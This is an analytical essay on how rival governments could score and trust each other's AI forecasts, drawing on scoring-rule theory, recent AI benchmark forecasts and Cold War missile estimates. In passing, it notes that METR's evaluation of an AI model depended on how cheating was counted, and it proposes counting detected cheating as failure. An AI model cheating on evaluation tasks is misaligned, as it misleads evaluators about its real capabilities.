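The forecaster can't change $q(1-q)$, so it does best to make $p$ equal to $q$. If it believes the probability is 70%, announcing 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.21, while announcing 50% or 90% gives 0.25. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters do best, on expectation, by reporting what they believe. Many natural-looking rules aren't proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, the same forecaster would expect 0.42 for announcing 70% but only 0.30 for announcing 100%, and so would claim certainty.

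### When the forecaster wants something else

Governments also care about how a rival reacts. Suppose Beijing values each ten-point rise in its announced probability as much as taking 0.02 off its Brier score. It then wants to minimise

$$(p-q)^2 - 0.2p$$

and the best announcement is ten points above its true belief. It says 80% instead of 70%, gaining 0.02 in influence and losing 0.01 in accuracy. A smaller stake would lead to a smaller exaggeration, but never to none, because the penalty grows with the square of the distortion while the benefit grows in proportion to it.

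*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) analyses a listener who chooses between separate decisions, such as tightening export controls or leaving them alone. A forecaster who prefers one decision has a reason to misreport whenever the truth would lead to another. The listener can remove that reason by compensating the forecaster for any loss when the listener acts on the truth. That might work with a consultant, but to use it with Beijing, Washington would have to know how much Beijing dislikes each possible American response and compensate it accordingly.

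A forecaster that wants only to be known for accuracy can still distort its forecasts. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows that an expert who wants to look well informed typically doesn't report truthfully, and can credibly convey only part of what they know. For example, an analyst with weak evidence against a common view might keep quiet, because listeners would probably take an unusual forecast as a sign of poor information.

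Fear of embarrassment causes a different distortion. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) points out that the quadratic rule, on which the Brier score is based, isn't proper for forecasters who dislike risk. For example, a delegation that dreads a very bad score might try to minimise the average of its squared scores. If it believes an event is 70% likely, it will then announce about 57%. Its rival might mistake this caution for ignorance or deceit.

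If the two governments checked only calibration, either could also hide information by blurring its forecasts. Jain and Perchet (2024), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, study an expert who must keep passing a calibration test but has an interest in what the listener does. In their example, the true chance of rain is 80% after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. They give three sets of forecasts for the same ten days, and it is easy to work out the scores:

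| Forecasts | Passes their calibration test | Calibration error $K$ | $R$ | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful: 80% or 20% | Yes | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Blurred: 60% or 40% | Yes | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Extreme: 100% or 0% | No | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The blurred forecasts pass the test even though they have the worst Brier score. Jain and Perchet prove that, over a long run, an informed expert can pass by merging its honest forecasts, as long as the merged numbers are right on average. For example, a government could announce 70% for twenty projects when it privately rates ten at 90% and ten at 50%. About fourteen would succeed, as forecast, but its rival could not tell from the forecasts which ten were more likely to succeed. The government's expected Brier score would worsen from 0.17 to 0.21, so the two governments should publish that score as well as a calibration table.

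### How long a record must be

A difference of 0.04 is hard to see in a short record. Suppose a series of events each have a 70% chance of happening, and one government always says 70% while the other always says 50%. When an event happens, the better forecaster scores 0.09 and the other 0.25, a gain of 0.16. When it doesn't happen, the better forecaster scores 0.49 and loses by 0.24. The average gain per question is

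$$0.7 \times 0.16 - 0.3 \times 0.24 = 0.04$$

with a standard deviation of about 0.18. If the questions are independent, the standard error of the average after $n$ questions is $0.18/\sqrt{n}$. Statisticians usually want a difference of at least 1.96 standard errors before they rule out luck, and the expected difference reaches that level at about 81 questions.

Even then, the better forecaster has only about an even chance of passing the threshold, because half the time its actual lead will be smaller than expected. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 165 questions. If ten questions closed every quarter, this would take just over four years, during which either government might replace the people who made the forecasts.

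The number of questions grows quickly as the forecasts get closer. If the true probability is $q$ and the worse forecaster is off by $d$, the expected difference reaches 1.96 standard errors after

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 4q(1-q)}{d^2}$$

questions. For events with a 70% chance, this gives:

| Error of the worse forecaster | Questions to reach 1.96 standard errors | Questions for an 80% chance of detection |
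|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 81 | 165 |
| 10 points | 323 | 660 |
| 5 points | 1,291 | 2,640 |

In the earlier example, Beijing added ten points to each forecast to influence Washington. Washington would need more than 300 independent questions to have even odds of detecting this from the scores. Brier scores can therefore help identify a wildly inaccurate forecaster within a few years, but a government could bias its forecasts slightly for decades without being detected.

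### Many questions on one trend

Questions about AI are rarely independent. A better training method could raise models' scores on mathematics, programming and hacking tests in the same month, and a government that had expected slow progress would be wrong about all three. If the score differences on any two questions have a correlation of $r$, then $n$ questions carry as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

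independent ones. As $n$ grows, this approaches $1/r$ but never exceeds it. With a correlation of only 0.1, 81 questions are worth nine independent ones, 165 are worth 9.5, and a million are still worth fewer than ten.

If the true probability is 70% on each of ten effective questions, a government that says 70% should expect to lead one that says 50% by only about 0.7 standard errors. For the expected lead to reach 1.96 standard errors, the worse forecaster would have to say about 13%, which is nearly 60 points too low. So even if two governments forecast hundreds of results on one AI trend, a clear lead for one of them could be almost no evidence that it was more skilful.

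The governments could learn much more by spreading their questions over unrelated subjects. Two hundred questions on one trend, with a correlation of 0.1 between any two, give less information than ten independent questions. If they instead asked ten questions on each of twenty subjects, with the same correlation within each subject and none between subjects, the 200 questions would give as much information as about 105 independent ones. The subjects might include chip prices, power-station construction, patent disputes and foreign election results.

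A government that makes good forecasts about power stations may not make good ones about AI. A broad record mostly shows whether its analysts are careful and whether its officials let them report what they think. That would still be useful, since a rival mainly worries that someone is manipulating the numbers. However, a government may be honest about foreign elections because it has nothing to gain from lying about them.

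### How someone ignorant can pass a test

A listener could not certify a single forecaster in isolation, even with an unlimited supply of questions. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) treats forecasting as a game against an opponent, Nature, who chooses the weather. Nature can defeat any forecaster that doesn't randomise by sending rain whenever the forecast chance of rain is below 50% and sunshine whenever it is 50% or higher, so that the forecasts never match the weather. But a forecaster that chooses its numbers partly at random can become calibrated on any sequence of outcomes without knowing anything about the weather.

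The proof starts with an easier problem. Suppose the forecaster knew each day's odds in advance, but not the outcome. The forecaster could announce those odds, rounded to the nearest percentage point, and would be close to calibrated whatever the odds were. The minimax theorem of game theory then implies that there must be a single randomised method that works almost as well for every set of odds, even when the forecaster doesn't know them.

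Sandroni's *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (2003) extended the result far beyond calibration. It covers any test that gives a verdict after a fixed number of questions and that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities has a 95% chance of passing, whatever those probabilities are. Sandroni proved that someone who knows only the test can also have at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever happens. Foster and Vohra explain that keeping the test secret wouldn't help, because a forecaster can treat a secret test as a random mixture of known ones. Shmaya later proved that every test in a very broad mathematical class, the Borel tests, can be manipulated this way.

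On a test with one question, someone who knew that an event had a 30% chance scores the same as someone who guessed 30%. A test that must never fail a true expert therefore has to pass nearly everyone. More questions provide more data, but they also allow more patterns that a true expert might have known about.

A proper score doesn't remove the problem either. A Brier score of 0.21 is the best possible if each event had a 70% chance, but poor if better analysts could have predicted most of the outcomes. The listener can't tell which is the case without knowing the true probabilities, which are what it needs the forecaster to estimate.

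These results come from a branch of game theory that *Calibration and Expert Testing* (Olszewski, 2015) calls "strategic hypothesis testing". They describe a worst case, in which the tester assumes nothing about how the world works and an ignorant forecaster can do unlimited calculation. Foster and Vohra describe a test that is quick to run, but that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, a problem so hard that many commercial codes rely on it. Stewart shows that testing is also generally possible if the tester starts with some beliefs about the process being forecast and accepts a small chance, judged by those beliefs, of failing a true expert.

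Washington and Beijing both have such beliefs. Neither is likely to think that chip output will alternate between zero and ten million in whatever pattern makes a forecast wrong. The theorems are still a good reason not to accept a certificate showing only that a rival's forecasting office passed a test.

### Two forecasters side by side

Comparing two forecasters makes the problem easier. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) show in *Comparative Testing of Experts* that if one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify that expert within a fixed time. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019) add a necessary exception in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* for cases where the two experts make nearly the same forecasts, so the choice between them matters little.

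The test multiplies together the probabilities that each forecaster gave to what actually happened. Suppose one government says 70% on ten questions, its rival says 50%, and seven of the events happen. The products are

$$0.7^7 \times 0.3^3 \approx 0.0022 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.5^{10} \approx 0.0010$$

Kavaler and Smorodinsky divide each product by the sum of the two, which gives the first government a rating of about 0.69 and its rival 0.31. If 35 of 50 events happened, the first government's rating would be 0.98. They prove that this is essentially the only test that does not depend on who the forecasters are and meets two other fairness conditions.

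A government can be rated highly and still be wrong. In one example, rain depends on the toss of a fair coin. One forecaster always says 60% and the other always says 10%. Both are wrong, but the test will eventually rate the one who says 60% higher. Washington and Beijing could guard against this by scoring their own forecasts alongside a simple public benchmark, such as a line that extends the past two years' trend. A government that beat its rival but lost to the benchmark would have shown little forecasting skill.

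Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, propose cross-calibration. A tester takes all the occasions when one forecaster said 40% and the other said 30%, and checks how often the event happened. The frequency can't be both 40% and 30%, so if this disagreement keeps recurring, at least one forecaster will fail. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities will pass whatever the other does. An ignorant forecaster tested alongside such an expert will fail under most possible processes, in a technical sense of "most".

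If neither forecaster knows the truth, a stricter version of the test still prevents both from passing except on a small set of outcomes, but it sometimes fails a true expert. The test works only if the forecasters don't coordinate, because together they could use the methods that defeat a test of a single forecaster. Rivals seem unlikely to conspire, but both might copy the same public forecast.

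*Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Strähl and Ziegel, 2015) turned the idea into statistical tests and applied them to the Bank of England's inflation forecasts. Two governments would need a lot of data to run such tests on their own forecasts. If each rounded its forecasts to the nearest 10%, there would be 121 possible pairs, and it would take about 90 independent questions where one government forecast 40% and the other 30% to tell a true rate of 40% from one of 30%. It would be more practical to group the pairs more broadly, for example by combining all those in which Beijing's forecast was at least 20 points higher.

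When rivals forecast side by side, the most useful questions are those on which they disagree, because agreement can't show who is better. Each could propose half the questions, as with jointly written test tasks. They should exchange forecasts simultaneously, for instance as sealed commitments, so that neither can copy the other. They should also publish their average scores instead of just naming a winner, because a government that was behind and cared only about winning might gamble on extreme forecasts.

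### What to settle before the first forecast

Both governments need to agree in advance on resolution criteria, the rules that settle whether a forecast came true. They might ask, for example, "Before 1 July 2028, will METR publish a 50% time horizon of at least 160 hours for any AI model, counting detected cheating as failure?" This question specifies a publisher, a threshold and a rule for cheating. The governments would still need to agree on whether METR's first estimate or a later correction counts, and what happens if METR replaces its tasks or closes.

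The choice of data source can decide whether a forecast is scored as correct. China's two official totals for computing capacity in June 2026 are 2,185 and 2,400 EFLOPS, so a forecast that capacity would pass 2,300 by then would be wrong by the first total and right by the second. An American forecaster and a Chinese one who disagreed on this question could each claim to be right and accurately cite an official figure.

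Some cases will need judges, because nobody can anticipate every ambiguity. Each government could choose one judge, and those two could choose a third. If the forecasts stayed sealed until the judges had ruled on each outcome, the judges would not know for certain which side their ruling helped, although they could often guess.

Neither government should be able to void a question itself, because it could improve its score by voiding its misses. Suppose a government forecasts 70% on twenty questions, and fourteen of the events happen. Its Brier score is 0.21. If it finds excuses to void three of its six misses, its score improves to 0.16 and it looks far more skilful than it is. A void question should also drop out of both governments' records. Conditional forecasts will often become void even if everyone is honest. If half of them depend on export rules that later change, the governments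 will need twice as many of these questions to build the same record.

Scoring too early can also make the less accurate government look better. A question about whether something will happen before July 2028 can resolve as "yes" at any time, but usually as "no" only at the deadline. Suppose one government gives a 70% chance to each of twenty such events, and the other gives 40%. If five events have happened by mid-2027, the governments' average Brier scores on those five are 0.09 and 0.36, and the first government looks much better because lower scores are better. If five more happen by the deadline and ten don't, the final scores are 0.29 and 0.26, and the second government is slightly ahead. The two governments should therefore score a set of questions only after all of them have closed.

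### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can also alter the outcome used to score it. Suppose a serious AI accident has a 90% chance of happening if nobody gives a warning, and each ten points of published warning lowers that chance by five points because governments take precautions. An analyst who announces 90% brings the chance down to 45% and can expect a Brier score of 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 for announcing 50%. The 90% warning may still be the more valuable forecast, because it leads governments to take more precautions.

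In this example, 60% is the forecast consistent with its own effect, because it leads to precautions that bring the chance down to exactly 60%. Its expected score is 0.24. But a forecaster who wants the best score may choose a different number. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that every strictly proper rule has cases where another number scores better, and that under fairly mild conditions the best-scoring forecast is almost never the consistent one.

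The problem can be much worse when a forecast makes an event more likely. Suppose there is a 30% chance that China will start a vast AI project if Washington forecasts a 0% chance. Beijing would take a higher forecast as a sign that Washington is preparing to race, so each ten points added to the forecast would raise the true chance by five. A forecast of 60% would again match the true chance, with an expected score of 0.24. If Washington forecast 100%, the true chance would be only 80%, but its expected score would improve to 0.20. A contest in accuracy would then reward Washington for an exaggeration that made the race more likely.

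The two governments could limit these effects by making two sets of forecasts. They would seal the first set to build a record and show each other the second to guide decisions. The forecasts in the second set would be conditional, for example on neither government taking new precautions.

A good record on sealed questions wouldn't prove that the open forecasts were honest. To discourage exaggeration, each government could also seal a forecast for every question it answers openly, under the same condition. If Beijing openly said 85% and its sealed forecast later turned out to be 70%, Washington would know that Beijing had exaggerated. Beijing could avoid being caught by sealing 85% as well, but this would worsen its score by about 0.02 per question on average, a small penalty to accept for influencing a rival's plans.

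## What the record of AI and arms forecasts shows

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has published a record of its AI forecasts scored against outcomes. Private forecasters have published several such records, and American officials made many forecasts about Soviet weapons that historians can compare with what the Soviet Union built. None of these forecasts were made to be shared with a rival, so we can only infer from them how accurate a shared forecast would be. But their errors give a rival some idea of how wrong an honest forecaster can be.

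### The cautious forecasts of 2022

In 2022, 169 people entered the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on subjects such as AI or nuclear war, and others were superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to resolve. Both groups had given low probabilities to what AI went on to achieve:

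| Result | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

All four results depended on progress in language models, so they are much weaker evidence than four independent misses would be. The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

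Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts but still did not beat the trend rule. The institute points out that many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which such rules tend to predict well.

Forecasters also underestimated AI progress in an earlier experiment by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, which ran from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Steinhardt and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus were the best calibrated. Superforecasters working through the company Hypermind underestimated progress the most.

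The tournament ended shortly before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and today's forecasters know what happened next. So a rival state would be unwise to adjust every 2026 AI forecast upward just because forecasts in 2022 were too low.

### Errors in both directions since 2025

More recent forecasters have expected progress too early as well as too late. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, most of whom found it through AI Digest's newsletter or X posts. Half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030.

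In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming and then becomes superintelligent within a year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group compared its early predictions with what had happened. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of experts and superforecasters, whose results appear in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

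| Made | Forecaster | Question | Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | Survey of 421 people | SWE-Bench Verified (programming), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Haste |
| Start of 2025 | Same survey | Cybench (hacking), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Caution |
| Start of 2025 | Same survey | OSWorld (using a computer), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Caution |
| Start of 2025 | Same survey | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Almost none |
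| Start of 2025 | Same survey | Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Caution |
| April 2025 | AI Futures Project | SWE-Bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Haste |
| April 2025 | AI Futures Project | An AI company is valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | Haste |
| Nov–Dec 2025 | Institute's experts | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) (programming), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | Caution |
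| April–May 2026 | Institute's experts | Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Open, probably caution |

The survey's median forecasts for the four tests missed by an average of 10 percentage points. Some respondents guessed low on the hacking test because they expected companies to keep high scores quiet to avoid scrutiny. Some guessed high on SWE-Bench Verified because they expected companies to tune their models for the test.

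The close match between the forecast and the FrontierMath result may be partly luck, because errors in the test generally lowered scores. The best model of 2025 would probably have scored higher on the corrected version, and the forecast would have looked too low.

The miss on LiveCodeBench Pro was less serious than it looks. The institute's median expert did not expect a model to score 33% until the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so soon after the survey closed. A reader commenting on the institute's post noted that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the experts' forecast of 14% amounts to about two. With so few problems, a model that scores 33% could have a true success rate between about 12% and 62%.

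The experts started from a best measured 80% time horizon of 1.5 hours and expected it to slightly more than double by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. That already exceeded the public's median forecast of 3 hours. If the horizon then kept doubling every four months, it would reach about 12 hours by the end of December.

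### How a scenario can be both too fast and too slow

The AI Futures Project estimated that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*. SWE-Bench Verified was one of the clearest misses, with scores rising 2.5 points by mid-2025 instead of the predicted 13. The overall figure depends on how the graders weight the predictions. Weighting all fifteen equally gives a median pace of 84%, largely because seven concern compute, which was mostly on schedule. The group preferred the less flattering figure, which makes its grading more believable.

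It also had two versions of its forecast for METR's 80% time horizon. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from its April 2025 model, but 0.66 times the pace of the path in its published graph, which contained an error. A government in the same position would be tempted to claim that it had meant the more accurate path all along. Two governments could prevent this by sealing the model and its settings along with the forecast.

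By November 2026, the same scenario looked less hasty on one important measure. *AI 2027* projected that AI would make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR investigated Anthropic and concluded that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate (range 1.3 to 3), and that AI had probably caused most of the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger TheZvi judged this several months ahead of the scenario. He noted that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

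Those forecasts aren't quite comparable with METR's result. If progress doubled and AI caused 60% of the increase, AI alone would account for a 1.6-fold speedup. Outsiders also have trouble checking the finding because, according to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Anthropic required METR to redact some of the most important evidence. Naam adds that two economists attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs.

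Self-graded records that give no probabilities are even harder to interpret. The annual State of AI Report counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025. How impressive that 48% hit rate is depends on how bold the predictions were. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a well-known 2024 essay that predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. It rates three major predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that openly available models would fade. That error matters to any forecast about China because leading Chinese developers publish many of their models' weights.

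### Dates that move before anyone can score them

Forecasts of when AI will reach distant milestones have moved both later and earlier. Between the end of 2024 and July 2026, the median date on Metaculus for the first general AI system moved from about 2031 to October 2032. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later during 2025, then earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. An AI company with an automated coder would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports that the group moved its dates slightly earlier again in August and revised its model.

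Nobody can check these revisions against outcomes yet, and they are not necessarily a bad sign, because forecasters should change their dates when new evidence arrives. But Kokotajlo changed his forecast partly because METR switched to a new set of tasks. If Washington changed a shared forecast by 18 months between two meetings, Beijing would want to know how much of the change came from new models and how much from a change in how models were tested.

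The conditions attached to a forecast can also make it impossible to score. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the original forecast behind *AI 2027*, assumed no large catastrophe, no serious supply chain disruption and no slowdown imposed by governments or the companies themselves. If one company paused training for several weeks, whoever scored the forecast would have to decide whether that counted as a slowdown.

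### One series, three projections

Forecasters who accept the same measurements can still disagree widely about next year. METR's table of January 2026 gave Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, a 50% time horizon of 320 minutes. If the horizon doubles every $d$ days, then after $t$ days it will be

$$H(t) = 320 \times 2^{t/d}$$

minutes. The result after a year depends mostly on which part of the past the forecaster uses to choose $d$:

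| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Horizon after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | Close to the seven months METR first reported for 2019 to 2025 | 18 hours |
| 131 days | METR's January 2026 trend since 2023 | 37 hours |
| 89 days | METR's January 2026 trend since 2024 | 91 hours |

The rates range from a little over threefold a year, which *METR time horizons now 10x year* gives as METR's old estimate, to about 17-fold. A forecaster can defend either end of this range, because a longer history is less sensitive to a few unusual models, while a recent trend may better reflect current training methods. A government that wanted to sound alarming or reassuring could pick the period that suited it without falsifying any data.

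In March 2026 METR corrected its analysis, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. If the full cut applied to Claude Opus 4.5, the starting point for the projections, the lowest and highest projections would fall to about 14 and 73 hours.

The lowest projection, which implied a horizon of about 8 hours by the end of March 2026, already looks wrong. The highest implied about 14 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the preview of Claude Mythos, which METR tested that month, at 16 hours or more, though the estimate has a wide margin of error and METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable on those tasks. A forecaster could therefore score the 8-hour projection for March, but nobody can tell whether the true horizon in November was nearer to 37 hours or 91.

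Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update to METR's tasks on 20 November, under a title that describes the relevant abilities as both improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added tasks it estimates would take people far longer than its earlier ones, along with open-ended tasks that call for judgement. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

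Longer tasks would help distinguish between the projections, but a forecaster whose projection referred to the January tasks could reject a result from the November ones. Other recent tests leave similar room for dispute. In September, METR (2026) used five tasks and ten working days of access to assess Claude Opus 5.5's likely effect on AI research. METR's earlier result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating.

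A reanalysis suggests that the trend is more trustworthy than any single point on it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%. Over a year, an error of up to 10% in the 89-day doubling time would change the projection of 91 hours to anything from about 70 to 125 hours.

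### Test hours and working hours

A time horizon measured on METR's tasks also poorly predicts how long AI can work unaided inside a company. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. These figures imply that, in OpenAI's real work, the tasks its agents complete half the time are only a few hours long.

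The gap is wider at 80% success. Naam calculates a horizon of about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes for Google. Estimates that extrapolate from test scores are 33 and 41 times as long. If horizons double every four months, a 33-fold difference equals about 20 months of progress.

Part of this gap comes from differences in the people AI is compared with. Naam notes that a specialist may finish a task up to ten times as fast as the skilled generalists whose times METR uses. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. The two measures could both be right, but if a government forecast "month-long tasks by 2028" without saying which one it used, its rival could misread the forecast by more than a year.

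### Compute forecasts

Forecasts of compute can be wrong even when the number of chips is known, because a company can choose not to use all the chips it has. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. If the largest training run had kept growing 4.2-fold a year, GPT-5 would have used about twice as much compute as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI concluded that it probably used less than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI got better returns from putting more effort into the later stages of training on a smaller model. Someone who forecast GPT-5's abilities from its expected compute could therefore have been roughly right about the abilities even if the compute estimate was too high.

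AI companies don't have to disclose how much compute they use to train their models, which makes forecasts of it hard to check. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's best guess was that no leading company had carried out a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's, but it called its uncertainty extremely wide. The *International AI Safety Report* projected that by the end of 2026, the largest models would be trained with a hundred times as much compute as the largest models of 2023. If GPT-4 is the baseline, at an estimated $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, checking that projection will require finding out whether a company has used $2 \times 10^{27}$.

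Most forecasts of Huawei's 2025 output were too low. The US Commerce Department's ceiling was about a quarter of what IDC later counted, and McGuire's median was about half. Patel and colleagues, who based their September figure on the supply of dies and memory, came within 1% of IDC's count. They and McGuire both favoured strict export controls, so Beijing could not have used forecasters' policy views to decide which number to believe.

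### The missile gap

American forecasts of Soviet missiles were sometimes much further off. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, officials in Washington feared that it would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. The intelligence agencies' joint estimates changed as follows:

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 10 prototypes by mid-1959 |
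| August 1958 | Capacity to have 100 in 1960, and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 launchers in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers at that time |

Later evidence indicated that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles deployed in 1961. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, tended to give the highest estimates of the Soviet force, and the Army and Navy gave lower ones. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the high estimates by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

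The estimate of August 1958 described what Soviet industry could build, but politicians and journalists treated it as a prediction. The first Soviet ICBM was huge and took hours to prepare, so Khrushchev decided to wait for a better one. As with GPT-5, outsiders guessed too high because they assumed the builder would do as much as it could.

American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, so the lack of missile sightings proved little. Satellites began returning film in August 1960, and a year of photographs settled how many missiles the Soviet Union had, which analysts had debated for three years. The estimate fell to about a fifth of its earlier level between June and September 1961, though the photographs could only show how many missiles existed at the time.

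### Wohlstetter's 51 forecasts

In the next decade, American forecasts of Soviet missile numbers were too low. In 1965 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said that Soviet leaders had decided they had lost the race in numbers and weren't trying to catch up. By 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States.

Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who had made his name at the RAND Corporation, measured this error in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974). He wanted to refute the popular view that Washington drove the arms race by exaggerating the Soviet threat. He took 51 long-range forecasts of Soviet ICBMs, submarine-launched missiles and bombers from the annual statements of defense secretaries between 1962 and 1972, and compared them with what the Soviet Union later deployed. The forecasts usually gave a range:

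| Part of the range | Soviet deployment was higher | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Low end | 51 of 51 | 100% |
| Middle | 49 of 51 | 96% |
| High end | 42 of 51 | 82% |

Michael Nacht, an arms control specialist, and other critics objected to Wohlstetter's selection of forecasts. It began after the missile gap, so it left out the most famous overestimate. It covered launchers and bombers but not missile defences, where some American officials had expected far more than the 64 interceptors that the Soviet Union eventually deployed around Moscow. It also omitted short-range forecasts, which had been more accurate.

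The 51 forecasts are also weaker evidence than 51 independent forecasts would be, because officials repeated similar forecasts year after year and most of the forecasts missed the same Soviet build-up. If the errors in any two forecasts had a correlation of 0.5, all 51 would carry about as much information as two independent forecasts. Wohlstetter had good evidence that American officials underestimated that build-up, but much weaker evidence that they tended to underestimate Soviet forces in general.

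### Team B

Wohlstetter's work strengthened the case of critics who thought the CIA was too complacent. In 1976 the agency's director, George H. W. Bush, let outside experts examine the same intelligence as the CIA's analysts and write competing estimates. Three panels covered Soviet missile accuracy, air defences and strategic objectives. The panel on objectives, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, became known as Team B.

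Team B concluded that the CIA had paid too much attention to hardware and too little to Soviet ambitions, and had wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. Some defenders still credit Team B with taking Soviet ideas about fighting a nuclear war seriously. But many of its specific claims were wrong. For example, it expected the Soviet Union to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. Anne Hessing Cahn put the actual number at 235 in *Team B: The Trillion Dollar Experiment* (1993).

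Team B's reasoning about submarines was worse. The panel found no evidence that the Soviet Union had deployed a new system for detecting American submarines without using sound, but suggested that it might have done so anyway. No observation could count against such a forecast, because Team B could treat the lack of evidence as a sign of secrecy.

The exercise did not test the two views fairly, because its organisers chose panel members who were already pessimistic about Soviet intentions and set up no panel to argue that the CIA was too alarmed. A 1989 CIA review found that the agency's own estimates had also overstated the pace of Soviet modernisation from 1974 to 1986. Criticism partly justified by the errors of the 1960s had pushed estimates up just as Soviet spending on new weapons was levelling off.

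### How much a rival could rely on a forecast

Neither arms forecasts nor AI forecasts have erred consistently in one direction, so a fixed correction would have failed for both. American estimates of Soviet forces were too high around 1960, too low for most of the next decade and too high again after the mid-1970s. AI forecasters were too cautious in 2022 and made mistakes in both directions in 2025. Even if Beijing knew how the last American forecast had turned out, it could not improve the next one just by adding 20%.

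A badly wrong forecast is also weak evidence of deceit. The missile estimates of 1958 were secret assessments for American leaders, who had good reason to want the truth, yet they were off by a factor of a hundred. In the 2025 survey, honest forecasts of test scores were off by an average of 10 points. If a government skewed its forecasts of such scores by 10 points to influence a rival, the distortion would be no larger than the average honest error.

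The records support different degrees of reliance for different quantities:

| Quantity | Up to a year ahead | Several years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a named test | Useful, if the rival allows for errors of 10–20 points either way | Poor: a score that experts expected in 2030 came within months |
| Time horizon | Rough: reasonable trends differ fivefold | Little use without a test that can measure the result |
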